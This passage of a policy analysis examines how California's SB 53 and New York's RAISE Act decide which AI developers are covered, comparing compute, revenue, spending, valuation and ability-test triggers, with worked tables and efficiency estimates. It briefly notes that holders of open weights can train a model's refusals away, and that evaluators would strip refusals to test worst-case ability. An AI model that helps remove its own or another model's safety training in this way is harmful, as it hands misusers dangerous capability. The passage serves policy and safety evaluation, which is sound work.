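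Regulating the company would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, so a developer has to decide when a modification is substantial. Under the Carnegie proposal, a company might report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in any of its systems, and also before any major decision likely to add substantial ability or risk.

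Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect their test to need fewer updates. They count five to ten American companies that build frontier AI, and think this group and its spending will change much more slowly than the models do. Legislators without technical training could follow these changes, and regulators with little expertise or staff could concentrate on the companies that matter most.

The final version of SB 53 partly follows this approach. Ball and Ramakrishnan call a mixed design a sensible intermediate step. In that design, training one model with more than 10^26 operations triggers duties that apply to the company's conduct as a whole. SB 53 has a similar trigger, plus a revenue threshold, and its frameworks must cover internal governance and the security of unreleased weights. But the framework applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it could miss the danger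 from combining a frontier model with a weaker one.

The obvious way to evade a spending test is to divide the research among several companies that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such a scheme would be easy to notice with so few companies at the frontier. They do not discuss the harder problem of checking how much a company spends. Private companies seldom publish their research spending, and a large technology group would have to separate research on general-purpose AI from its other AI work. Its total revenue is much easier to establish.

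### The same two firms under each rule

Two hypothetical companies show how much the choice of test matters. The first is a laboratory with no sales that spends $2 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and has trained a model with 4 × 10^26 operations. The second is a profitable software company with $2 billion in annual sales that spends $300 million a year on AI research and has trained one model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. In the table, "full duties" means the duties of a large frontier developer under SB 53, whichever test triggers them.

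| Test for coverage | Laboratory with no sales | Profitable company |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations, as in the draft of 9 July 2025 | Full duties | Full duties |
| More than 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue, as in current law | Light duties | Full duties |
| Over $500 million in revenue, with no compute test | None | Full duties |
| Over $100 billion in revenue, as in the Texas proposal | None | None |
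| Over $1 billion a year on AI research, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest | Full duties | None |
| More than 10^26 operations and over $1 billion a year on AI research | Full duties | None |

Current law and the Carnegie proposal have opposite results for both companies. If the aim is early warning of new dangers, the laboratory is more important to watch, because it spends almost seven times as much on research and has the larger model. The cost of compliance doesn't justify exempting it either, since the illustrative $5 million a year would take 0.25 per cent of its research budget. The revenue test exempts the laboratory anyway, because it measures what customers pay a company, not what the company can spend.

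Under the spending test, by contrast, the software company could release a model well above the compute threshold without publishing a safety framework. Lowering the figure to $250 million would cover it, but would also bring in more of the young companies that Andreessen Horowitz wants to protect. According to Reason Foundation, Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute test and covers any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, so both companies would fall under it.

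The size of individual models would matter much less under a spending test. If the laboratory had kept every training run to 9 × 10^25 operations, California and New York would impose no duties on it, but the Carnegie test would still cover it.

A company with little revenue, a small research budget and a model below 10^26 operations meets none of the tests in the table, even if its model is dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this could become a serious problem if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They think regulating the leading companies would still be necessary, but perhaps not enough, and write that they have no very good answer for the rest. Strict limits on using or possessing such models could threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close cooperation between governments. In that situation, they would most confidently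 support massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure against misuse of AI.

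## The case for covering smaller and open-weight developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan have no very good answer for a small company whose model is dangerous despite being trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. People who want wider coverage see that company as the main reason to change the thresholds. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, and a model that helps someone kill 60 people is just as dangerous if its developer has 12 employees as if it is a large company's.

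The argument for covering only the leading developers also partly supports covering smaller ones. If dangerous abilities appear first in the most expensive models and later in cheaper ones, smaller developers will eventually have models with the abilities that justified regulating the leaders. Governments will have had time to prepare by then, but a smaller developer may have no safety team, and neither state's law will require it to disclose whether it tested its model.

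### Newsom's veto and the legislature's finding

When Governor Newsom vetoed California's first bill on frontier models, he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He warned in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the models the bill covered.

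Newsom also complained that SB 1047 would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted the law to consider whether a system is used in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. Those criteria suit software that screens job applicants or patients, but they would do little about a model that someone runs at home to plan an attack, because no regulator would see that use. Newsom gave no example of a small model that was already dangerous and proposed no threshold that would have covered one.

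A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. SB 53's lighter duties address his complaint about burdens, but his warning about a false sense of security applies equally to SB 53.

In finding (n) of *California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025), the legislature concedes that foundation models from "smaller companies or that are behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that new legislation may then be necessary. The finding does not mention the specialised models that worried Newsom, and a model trained only on protein sequences might not count as a foundation model.

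No provision of the act would automatically extend it to those smaller companies. The Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but with instructions to keep them focused on developers at the frontier and on "well-resourced" ones.

SB 53 also requires incident reports only for frontier models. It encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving their other foundation models. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations contributed to a mass poisoning, the act would not require its developer to tell the state.

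### Who makes the argument, and what they want

Some opponents of the laws also make this argument. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, wanted changes to SB 53 and asked Governor Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) argues that both bills "inappropriately focus on large developers" and that small entities can build "hugely influential and potentially risky models". The second phrase comes almost word for word from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as its example.

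CCIA's argument about size is a reason to replace the thresholds, but CCIA used it to argue for rejecting the bills and did not ask either state to add small developers. It wanted California to exempt developers from responsibility for models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified, and to let developers withhold more confidential information. Another trade group, BSA, objected that SB 53 regulated foundation models in general instead of high-risk uses of AI. Like Newsom's criteria, a law on high-risk uses would cover a small developer only if someone used its model in a regulated setting.

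Arnold and Bernardo (2025), researchers at the Institute for Law & AI writing in a personal capacity, commented on the expert group's draft in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They warned that cheaper training, distillation and greater use of computing power when a model answers "may mean that models below the threshold merit inclusion". They also thought that a model above the threshold might turn out to be harmless.

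Arnold and Bernardo did not want to cover every small developer immediately. They listed small businesses, start-ups and open-source developers among groups a law might exempt, and judged that current open-source systems did more good than harm. But they wanted regulators to be able to revise any open-source exemption as the evidence changed. A regulator might, for example, restrict open-source systems after showing that they materially increased a specific risk, that milder measures would not control it, and that the restriction was narrow.

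### Why open weights widen the gap

A developer cannot recall model weights after publishing them, so testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to review their risk assessments before deployment, but it does not require the same of a small company before it publishes its weights.

Other people can also change an open-weight model. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can train that refusal away or add specialised knowledge. At $2 per chip-hour and the speed assumed earlier, 10^23 operations of further training would cost about $139,000. A useful test therefore has to cover what the model could do after such changes, as well as how it behaves at release. In its July 2025 analysis of SB 53, the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer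 Protection (2025) noted that people can easily alter open-source tools and use them for harm, but also that independent experts can inspect open tools but not closed ones.

The revenue test creates another problem, because giving a model away earns little. Suppose two independent companies each train an equally capable model with 2 × 10^26 operations. One sells access to 5 million subscribers at $10 a month, earns $600 million a year and must publish a safety framework. The other publishes its weights, and 5 million people pay the same amount to cloud companies that host the model. This developer earns nothing, so it has only the light duties, and the cloud companies have no duties for the model because they did not train it. No one has to publish a safety framework for the second model, although it is as capable and as widely used as the first.

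This gap exists only for independent developers. Meta and Alibaba have also released open-weight models, but their other businesses put them far over the revenue threshold.

### Other possible triggers

The simplest change would be to lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, that much compute costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The lower threshold would probably cover the 33 models that Epoch AI listed in mid-2025, including Mistral Large 2 and GLM-4-Plus, but it would still exclude Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V2.

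Lowering the compute threshold alone would not require small companies to publish safety frameworks. Unless legislators also lowered or removed the revenue test, a developer with $50 million in revenue and a model at 3 × 10^25 operations would have to produce only the basic report and incident reports. Brookings reports that critics worry the current thresholds create a "regulatory cliff", with companies staying just below them to avoid the duties. Companies could still do this if the compute threshold were 10^25.

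Legislators could instead base coverage on what a model can do. Developers would run standard tests of, for example, how much the model improves a novice's plan for making a pathogen, and the full duties would apply above a certain score. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares this approach with the American limit on lead in children's products, which relies on laboratory tests. The expert group considered the approach promising because it targets the risk directly, but was unsure which tests were trustworthy enough. It suggested that the work of government testing institutes and the companies' own published thresholds could help build agreement.

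Arnold and Bernardo would combine the two approaches, using compute as an initial filter and then testing the abilities of models above the threshold. For example, every developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations might have to run the tests, but only those with high-scoring models would have to publish a framework. A small developer with a harmless model would pay only for the tests, though the rules would still miss a dangerous model trained with less compute.

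A developer learns a model's test score only after training it, so rules about how to train could not depend on that score. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection that companies would avoid testing is weaker for open-weight models, because anyone can download and test them. But outsiders can do so only after the developer has published the weights, when it is too late to stop the release over a bad result.

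Distilled models need their own rule. One option is a spending minimum like the $5 million in New York's repealed clause. The alternative is to add the compute of the larger teacher model to the smaller model's total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends this, as did the European Commission. If the teacher used 2 × 10^26 operations and the smaller model 2 × 10^24, the total would be 2.02 × 10^26, and the smaller model would exceed the current threshold however little it cost.

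To apply that rule, the smaller model's developer would need to know the teacher's compute, which is often secret. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* also favours leaving open resources out of the count, which could exempt anyone who distils from an open-weight teacher, depending on what counts as an open resource. Arnold and Bernardo suggest deciding by the purpose of each rule. One set of paperwork may be enough for a group of similar models, but rules meant to prevent a particular danger may have to cover distilled copies.

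Finally, a law could measure a developer's size by something other than revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of $1 billion a year in research spending. Another measure is valuation, the price investors put on the whole company when they last bought shares. A valuation test would almost certainly cover Safe Superintelligence, which has no sales. But valuations rise and fall with investors' mood, and private companies don't have to publish them. Both tests would cover rich developers with no sales but not small teams with little money, so neither would address Newsom's warning.

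The table applies each of these triggers, in place of both current tests, to two invented developers, a start-up and a small team. Both publish their weights and have no revenue. The start-up is worth $2 billion, spends $300 million a year on research and trained its model with 4 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of about $56 million. The small team is worth $20 million. It distilled someone else's 2 × 10^26-operation model into its own with 2 × 10^24 operations, at a cost of about $2.8 million.

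| Trigger for publishing a safety framework | Start-up | Small team |
|---|---|---|
| Current law: more than 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | No | No |
| More than 10^25 operations | Yes | No |
| More than 10^25 operations and a high score on ability tests | If its model scores high | No |
| High score on ability tests alone | If its model scores high | If its model scores high |
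| Official designation | If a regulator names its model | If a regulator names its model |
| More than 10^26 operations, counting the teacher's | No | Yes |
| Over $1 billion a year in research spending | No | No |
| Valuation over $500 million | Yes | No |

Only ability tests, official designation, or counting the compute used to train the teacher model can bring a small team under the law. Each requires information someone must first collect, whereas a developer already has records of its own compute and revenue.

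### Designation in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act sets a default threshold of 10^25 operations, whatever a developer earns, and regulators can also designate a model below it on other evidence. Besides the factors mentioned earlier, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists three kinds of evidence for designation: the number of parameters, the cost of training, and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also send a "qualified alert" about a model below the threshold.

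Suppose a small company publishes a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, and members of the panel find that it matches the best models at cyberattacks. They could issue an alert, and regulators could then designate the model. In California, the same finding would not change the company's duties until the legislature amended the act.

Designation spares harmless small developers, but it misses some dangerous models. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Regulators would therefore find it hard to use ability alone to designate a model two years behind the frontier, even if it could still guide a novice through making a pathogen. This makes the European scheme better at covering a small company that has caught up with the leaders than a cheap model that lags behind them. California's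 finding (n) mentions both cases.

Designation also takes time, and it could come after thousands of people had downloaded an open-weight model. The developer might still have to test its next model, but no one could recall the copies already downloaded.

A regulator with this power could surprise companies, extend the law too far or lack the expertise to use it well. Arnold and Bernardo recommend fixed review dates, notice to companies, and a clause limiting which models the regulator can add. Their sample clause would allow only models that are the most advanced in at least one field or that substantially raise the risk of a named harm. That wording could cover a specialised model if the law were not limited to foundation models.

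The Center for Data Innovation would prefer a single national definition. It wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write one that is based on the abilities that create the risks and can change as models improve.

### Replies from open-source developers and small teams

Open-source developers object above all to being held responsible for how other people use their models. In a June 2025 letter opposing the RAISE Act, the AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source model providers, researchers and nonprofits, called the compute threshold a "bad proxy for actual risk", but it did not ask New York to cover smaller developers instead. It called the bill's obligations on frontier model companies unworkable. It argued that an open model's developer cannot foresee and prevent every misuse, because the companies that deploy the model control how people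 use it. The group predicted a "de facto ban" on large open-source models in New York.

The AI Alliance's campaign page gave the example of the bill's requirement that developers report safety incidents within 72 hours, including unauthorised access to weights or unauthorised use of them after release. The developer of a published model cannot monitor every copy. CCIA (2025) raised the same concern about liability for third parties in its comments on the bill. The coalition letter published by CCIA (2024) had warned that SB 1047 would prevent developers from open-sourcing large models.

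These objections are strong against the two bills but weaker against a wider version of today's laws. Neither current law forbids releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and unauthorised access to weights is a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. Legislators can also write duties to fit open models. In July 2025 the California committee required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but exempted models they no longer controlled, because nobody can shut down every copy of a published model. A duty to test a model before release and publish the results would likewise require nothing of developers after they lost control of it.

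Opponents also fear indirect harm to companies that build on free models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Newsom that SB 1047 would deter start-ups from using open-source models to compete with larger companies. The AI Alliance expected developers to bar New York companies from using their models. How likely these predictions were to come true depended on duties much heavier than publishing a framework.

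Cost is the better objection to covering small developers. It would be right about a law that gave small teams the full duties of a large frontier developer. If compliance cost $5 million a year, the earlier illustrative figure, it would exceed the $2.8 million that the small team in the table spent on training. Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation*, an opinion article, argued that the RAISE Act's liability and audit rules would make it "incredibly difficult, if not impossible" for small teams to release open-source models. However, the bill that the legislature passed had no audit requirement and applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. CSET notes that a high compute threshold exempts smaller developers automatically, which appeals to people worried about competition.

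Arnold and Bernardo propose giving smaller developers fewer duties, such as requiring them to report but not to run the same tests. SB 53 already gives fewer duties to frontier developers below the revenue threshold, but the basic report they must publish doesn't cover dangerous abilities. Legislators could extend that report to smaller models and add a question about whether the developer tested for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and what it found. A team that had run no tests could tell the public so in a sentence.

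Open-source developers could also argue that one more free model adds little danger if equally capable ones are already available. This argument only partly fits SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can get from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. The exclusion doesn't cover information available only from rival developers' models.

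Every trigger in the table is harder to enforce against foreign developers. The AI Alliance complained that the RAISE Act would penalise American companies and leave out smaller foreign ones. A wider law could formally cover both, but a state has little power over a team abroad that has no staff, customers or property in the state. Because the team gives its model away, the state has no payments to block. New York could fine a Brooklyn start-up for failing to report its tests while New Yorkers kept downloading an equally capable model from a foreign team that had reported nothing.

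## Whether training compute still marks out dangerous models

The small team with a distilled model escapes both states' laws because the compute test counts the operations used to train a model, not what the model can do. That would not matter if every model able to cause a catastrophe had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Nobody could check this when the figure first appeared in federal policy in 2023, because no known model had taken that many. Models now exist on both sides of the threshold, and several groups have tried to measure how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls.

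### Why lawmakers chose compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argued for measuring training compute because it is related to how much harm a model can do. More compute lowers a model's error on its training task in a regular pattern that researchers call a scaling law, and lower error tends to improve performance on useful tasks. A model that performs better can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals. People also rely on it more, so its failures do more damage. These relationships are all loose, and Heim and Koessler called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

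They preferred training compute to closer proxies for practical reasons. A developer knows its compute before training begins, so a rule can apply during training, for example to protect the weights from theft. A cloud company can confirm the total from its usage records without seeing the model. A developer using the same methods cannot cut compute without making its model worse, but it might lower the model's score on a particular test while keeping most of the ability. Tests of ability are also hard to run well, because small changes in a question's wording can change the result and it is difficult to prove that a model lacks an ability.

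Heim and Koessler therefore wanted compute used only as a first filter, with capability tests deciding which safeguards a model needed. SB 53 partly follows this design by including capability thresholds in its safety frameworks, but it has no second filter for models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker took the opposite view in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), calling the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Small models were overtaking much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B did the same to a model more than 20 times its size. Hooker credited better data and training techniques. She also argued that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale, so nobody could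 know where to set a threshold.

Hooker's examples compare models by their number of weights, but a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a larger one trained on less. The paired models also come from different developers and years. The examples do show that compute is a poor way to compare models of different generations, but not that a developer can save compute without losing ability. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay lacked nuance about what a threshold can do. That reply works for a filter that regulators adjust often, but a number fixed in a statute has to compare generations, and there Hooker's objection is strong.

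Hooker also pointed out that no government had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26, and policymakers have not settled on one number since. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at the firm Cravath, write in their critique *Beyond FLOPs* that the US Treasury uses 10^25 operations in its ban on certain investments in Chinese AI, and 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological data. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four of them would prohibit training above a specific amount of compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

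Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that a regulator should choose a threshold of 10^26 only if it believed that no existing model had worrying abilities and wanted to examine the next ones closely. On that reasoning, the threshold identified new models rather than dangerous ones, and it began to go out of date when the first developer passed it.

### How quickly the compute for an ability falls

Better methods and data let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency and usually state it as a factor per year. The standard estimate for language models between 2012 and 2023 was a factor of 3, meaning that matching a given model took a third as much compute as it did a year earlier. The estimate comes from a 2024 study that covered models' original training runs.

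Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, updated it. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of ability. They then assumed that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

ability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k is how much ability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share methods and data and differ in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of ability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

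e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 5.9, or about 6.

The answer depends heavily on k, which differs between the Llama families. The first implies a factor of 5 a year, Llama 2 a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives faster rates. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours strict limits on AI development. For each level of ability, the analysis identifies the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, and fits a trend line to those records. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median level of ability, and by a factor of about 60 a year in a weighted average. This method comes closest to answering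 a lawmaker's question of how little compute someone needs to match an existing model. Its weakness is that developers can train a model to do well on known tests. A commenter on the full version thought the rates were reasonable for the fall in compute needed to reach a given benchmark score, but overestimated real progress.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter post, reviews published estimates of efficiency gains, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The author's best guess is about 10-fold, counting all stages of training, though he warns that his guess might change from day to day. The table shows what the main estimates imply if each rate held for three years. The Reason Foundation's figure is based on its statement that efficiency often doubles every 16 months.

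| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range | Compute needed after three years to match a model trained with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason Foundation | 1.7 | Not given | 2 × 10^25 |
| Standard estimate for 2012 to 2023 | 3 | Not given here | 4 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | 5 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 | 10^23 |
| MIRI, for the coming year | 20 | 2 to 200 | About 10^22 |

The figure in the second row is 10^26 ÷ (3 × 3 × 3), or about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. Some of this fall should already have happened. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in February 2025 would take about 1.3 × 10^25 at the end of 2026, or $18 million of computing at $2 a chip-hour. If it falls by a factor of 6, matching that model would take about 3.8 × 10^24, or $5 million. Either model would be far outside both states' laws.

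The fastest rates cannot continue for long. If efficiency improved 50-fold every year, the requirement would fall from 10^26 operations to 8 × 10^20 in three years, and a single H100-class chip could perform that many in 23 days at the speed assumed earlier. Slower rates would also eventually bring training within reach of a single chip. A run of 10^26 operations would take one H100-class chip almost 8,000 years. If efficiency improved sixfold every year, the same chip could do the equivalent training in one year after about five years of progress. With threefold annual improvement, that would take about eight years of progress. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

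### Whether the gains reach smaller training runs

All these estimates infer progress from finished models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested the methods themselves by training small models with and without each improvement. The 2024 study had found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Untested improvements added less than another tenfold, bringing the total to under a hundredfold.

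Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the remainder to two changes that save more compute in larger training runs. The first was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's chatbots use. Epoch AI reports that in the team's data, a transformer needed about 6 times less compute than an LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. The second was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. Together the two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains the team reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale.

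Developers had already made both changes by the time anyone trained a model with 10^26 operations. Rivals cannot gain from them again, so the compute needed to match such a model may fall more slowly than it has on average in the past. Gundlach and colleagues point out more generally that the rate of progress can look exponential relative to one starting model and be zero relative to another.

Smaller developers may also gain less from new algorithms, because some improvements pay off only at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that some brought almost no benefit, or hurt performance, without enough compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that future discoveries may likewise give little until a developer has the compute to exploit them. Leading companies can also keep improvements secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026)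 says this could slow smaller developers substantially, but expects them to catch up in the long run if the field shares any progress at all.

The largest experiment used about 10^18 operations, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results to 10^23, which is still a thousandth of the legal threshold. The experiments also left out most of the gains from better data and all those from later training, which probably explain much of the recent progress, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. The results give good reason to doubt the high estimates for a small team, but they don't justify a fixed threshold. For 10^26 operations to mean the same in 2028 as in 2025, efficiency would have to stop improving, and only Ho and colleagues' range in the table includes that possibility.

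### What a distilled copy keeps

Distillation is the quickest way for a small developer to benefit from someone else's compute. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the early example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of BERT's measured ability with 40 per cent fewer weights, and its training took about 3 per cent of the compute. If the same ratio held for a model trained with 10^26 operations, the copy would take 3 × 10^24 operations and cost about $4 million, just under the $5 million minimum in New York's repealed distillation clause.

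The same ratio may not hold today. BERT was a small model that analysed text and could not hold a conversation, and the 97 per cent is an average over tests of language understanding, which can hide the loss of a rare skill. A copy learns from the examples its developer collects, so one trained on a chatbot's answers to customers may write and reason almost as well as the original without having picked up its knowledge of virology. The owner of the large model could also cause this loss deliberately by blocking dangerous questions. However, a developer who wanted that knowledge in the copy could collect examples of it, or add it afterwards by fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

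The DistilBERT result therefore shows that a copy trained with little compute can keep most of a model's general ability, so the copy's compute alone is a bad guide. This is a narrower claim than critics of compute thresholds sometimes make. Finding out whether the copy also keeps the abilities that SB 53 defines as catastrophic requires separate tests on the original and the copy. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their data because those models' own training compute can be misleading, so their efficiency estimate, a factor of 6, does not include gains from distillation.

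### Ability from later training

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in the original training run. Fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent, and the largest addition they knew of for a general-purpose model was 14 per cent. They thought that later improvements could help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, but were unlikely to let it skip several generations.

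Reasoning models put that expectation to a hard test. Every model that raised the frontier on Ho and colleagues' scale after October 2024 was of this kind. Epoch AI has concluded that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the scale and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. The gap of 0.56 is about a year's progress at the frontier. Using the average value of k, the extra compute that would have closed the gap without better methods is:

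e^(0.56 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 28 times the compute of GPT-4.5.

A developer raised model ability in six months by as much as a 16-fold increase in compute would have, based on the Llama 2 value of k, or about a 100-fold increase, based on the Llama 3.1 value. The developer probably used less compute than that. The estimate includes the effects of better data and other improvements as well as reinforcement learning, so it does not measure reasoning alone.

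GPT-5, the highest-scoring model on Ho and colleagues' list, may not have counted as a frontier model under SB 53. It would have fallen below the law's compute threshold if GPT-4.5 used about two-thirds of that amount, as Epoch roughly estimates, and GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

California and New York count reinforcement learning towards the total, which makes their test better than one that counts only the original training run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses compute in the original run as its example of how a regulatory proxy can go wrong. But counting later compute only helps if there is a lot of it. When a modest amount of reinforcement learning makes a model much more capable, the total barely changes.

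### Ability from computation at use

A user can also get more from a model by using more computing on each answer, so that the model reasons for longer or attempts a problem many times and keeps the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing thresholds and finds none that imposes a duty based on this computing. It suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer and makes repeated attempts, but it gives no measurements to support these figures.

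The claim is at least consistent with a common model of the trade-off between training compute and compute per answer. According to *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), the model assumes that doubling the first and halving the second leaves performance unchanged. An AI model with a hundredth of the training compute would then need a hundred times as much compute per answer to perform as well. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, the smaller model's answers would cost $1 each. That would ruin a service that gives 10 million answers a day, but someone planning an attack might need 5,000 answers, which would cost $5,000. The higher cost per answer would therefore protect the large companies' market but do little to prevent a catastrophe.

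The trade probably works better for some dangers than for others. A program can test thousands of attempts at breaking into a computer and keep the one that succeeds. A procedure for growing a pathogen cannot be checked so quickly, and longer reasoning cannot easily supply a fact that the model never learned. The paper also predicts diminishing returns as developers add more compute at this stage.

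Arnold and Bernardo defend training compute on different grounds. They observe that, for any fixed amount of computing per answer, the model with more training compute tends to perform better, and that anything a user does to strengthen a small model can also strengthen a large one. This is a sound reason to expect the largest models of a given year to be the most capable. But models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may still be dangerous, because a small model given a lot of computing per answer today can surpass the level a large one reached two years ago.

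### Whether the largest models still lead

When GPT-4 was the leading model, it was easy to defend the expectation that new dangers appear first in the most expensive models. Until then, as Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued, frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

Later results mostly fit that pattern. GPT-4, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 score progressively higher on Ho and colleagues' scale, in the same order as Epoch's estimates of their compute. GPT-5 is an exception. Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably is too, since it outscored GPT-4.5 and Epoch's range for its compute lies mostly below GPT-4.5's estimate. Ranking models by compute still roughly matches ranking them by score, but the exceptions are among the best models of 2025.

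Outsiders cannot extend the comparison to 2026 because so few developers have disclosed how much compute they used to train that year's models. Even if the companies with the largest clusters still lead, that would not show that compute is the reason, because they also employ many of the strongest researchers and buy the best data.

There is even less evidence about new dangers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Epoch speculatively estimates that Opus 4 is above the threshold. OpenAI also applied stricter biological safeguards to GPT-5 as a precaution, though GPT-5 may be below the threshold. These cases support watching the companies with the most advanced models, but they do not show that danger starts at 10^26 operations.

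Training compute is a weaker sign of danger in specialised biological models. Heim and Koessler note that tools for tasks such as predicting protein structures take about a hundred times less compute than general models, and that data quality matters much more for them. The federal order set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data, but neither state copied it.

### Two kinds of error

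A higher threshold covers fewer harmless models but misses more dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should carry light duties, so that covering a harmless model imposes little burden. Publishing a safety framework is a lighter duty than needing permission to release a model, so covering some harmless models is tolerable. Missing a dangerous model leaves the public without any account of how its developer tested it.

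Whether the legal threshold of 10^26 operations is now too low or too high depends on what lawmakers want it to do. In 2024 Heim and Koessler placed 10^26 to 10^27 operations above the frontier, 10^25 to 10^26 at the frontier and 10^24 to 10^25 below it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of the largest training runs at about fourfold a year. At that rate, every boundary would rise sixteenfold in two years, so the frontier would begin at 1.6 × 10^26, just above the legal threshold. The threshold has become too low for watching for new abilities, since it will cover more and more models whose abilities are no longer new. But if lawmakers want to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, it has become too high, because that ability now requires less compute.

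Developers' reactions could add to the second error. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that some developers will stop training just short of the threshold, making their models more prone to errors, and that others will choose designs that use less compute. Google DeepMind's Griffin, one such design, matched transformers after training on less than a sixth as much text. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* also predicts that thresholds will push developers towards efficiency. But developers already have a stronger reason to save compute. Halving a run of 2 × 10^26 operations saves about $139 million at $2 a chip-hour, far more than the illustrative $5 million a year for compliance. The duties matter most to a developer that could stop slightly below the threshold without making its model much less capable.

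Tests could measure both errors. Evaluators would give the same tasks in planning a biological attack and breaking into computer systems to general-purpose models whose training compute is known, starting at perhaps 10^24 operations. They would first remove the models' trained refusals, add specialised training and allow plenty of computing per answer, because an attacker could do the same. Experts would decide before testing what score counts as dangerous. The results below are invented and cover 40 models, 5 of which pass that score.

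| Threshold | Models covered | Harmless models covered | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| 10^26 | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| 10^27 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

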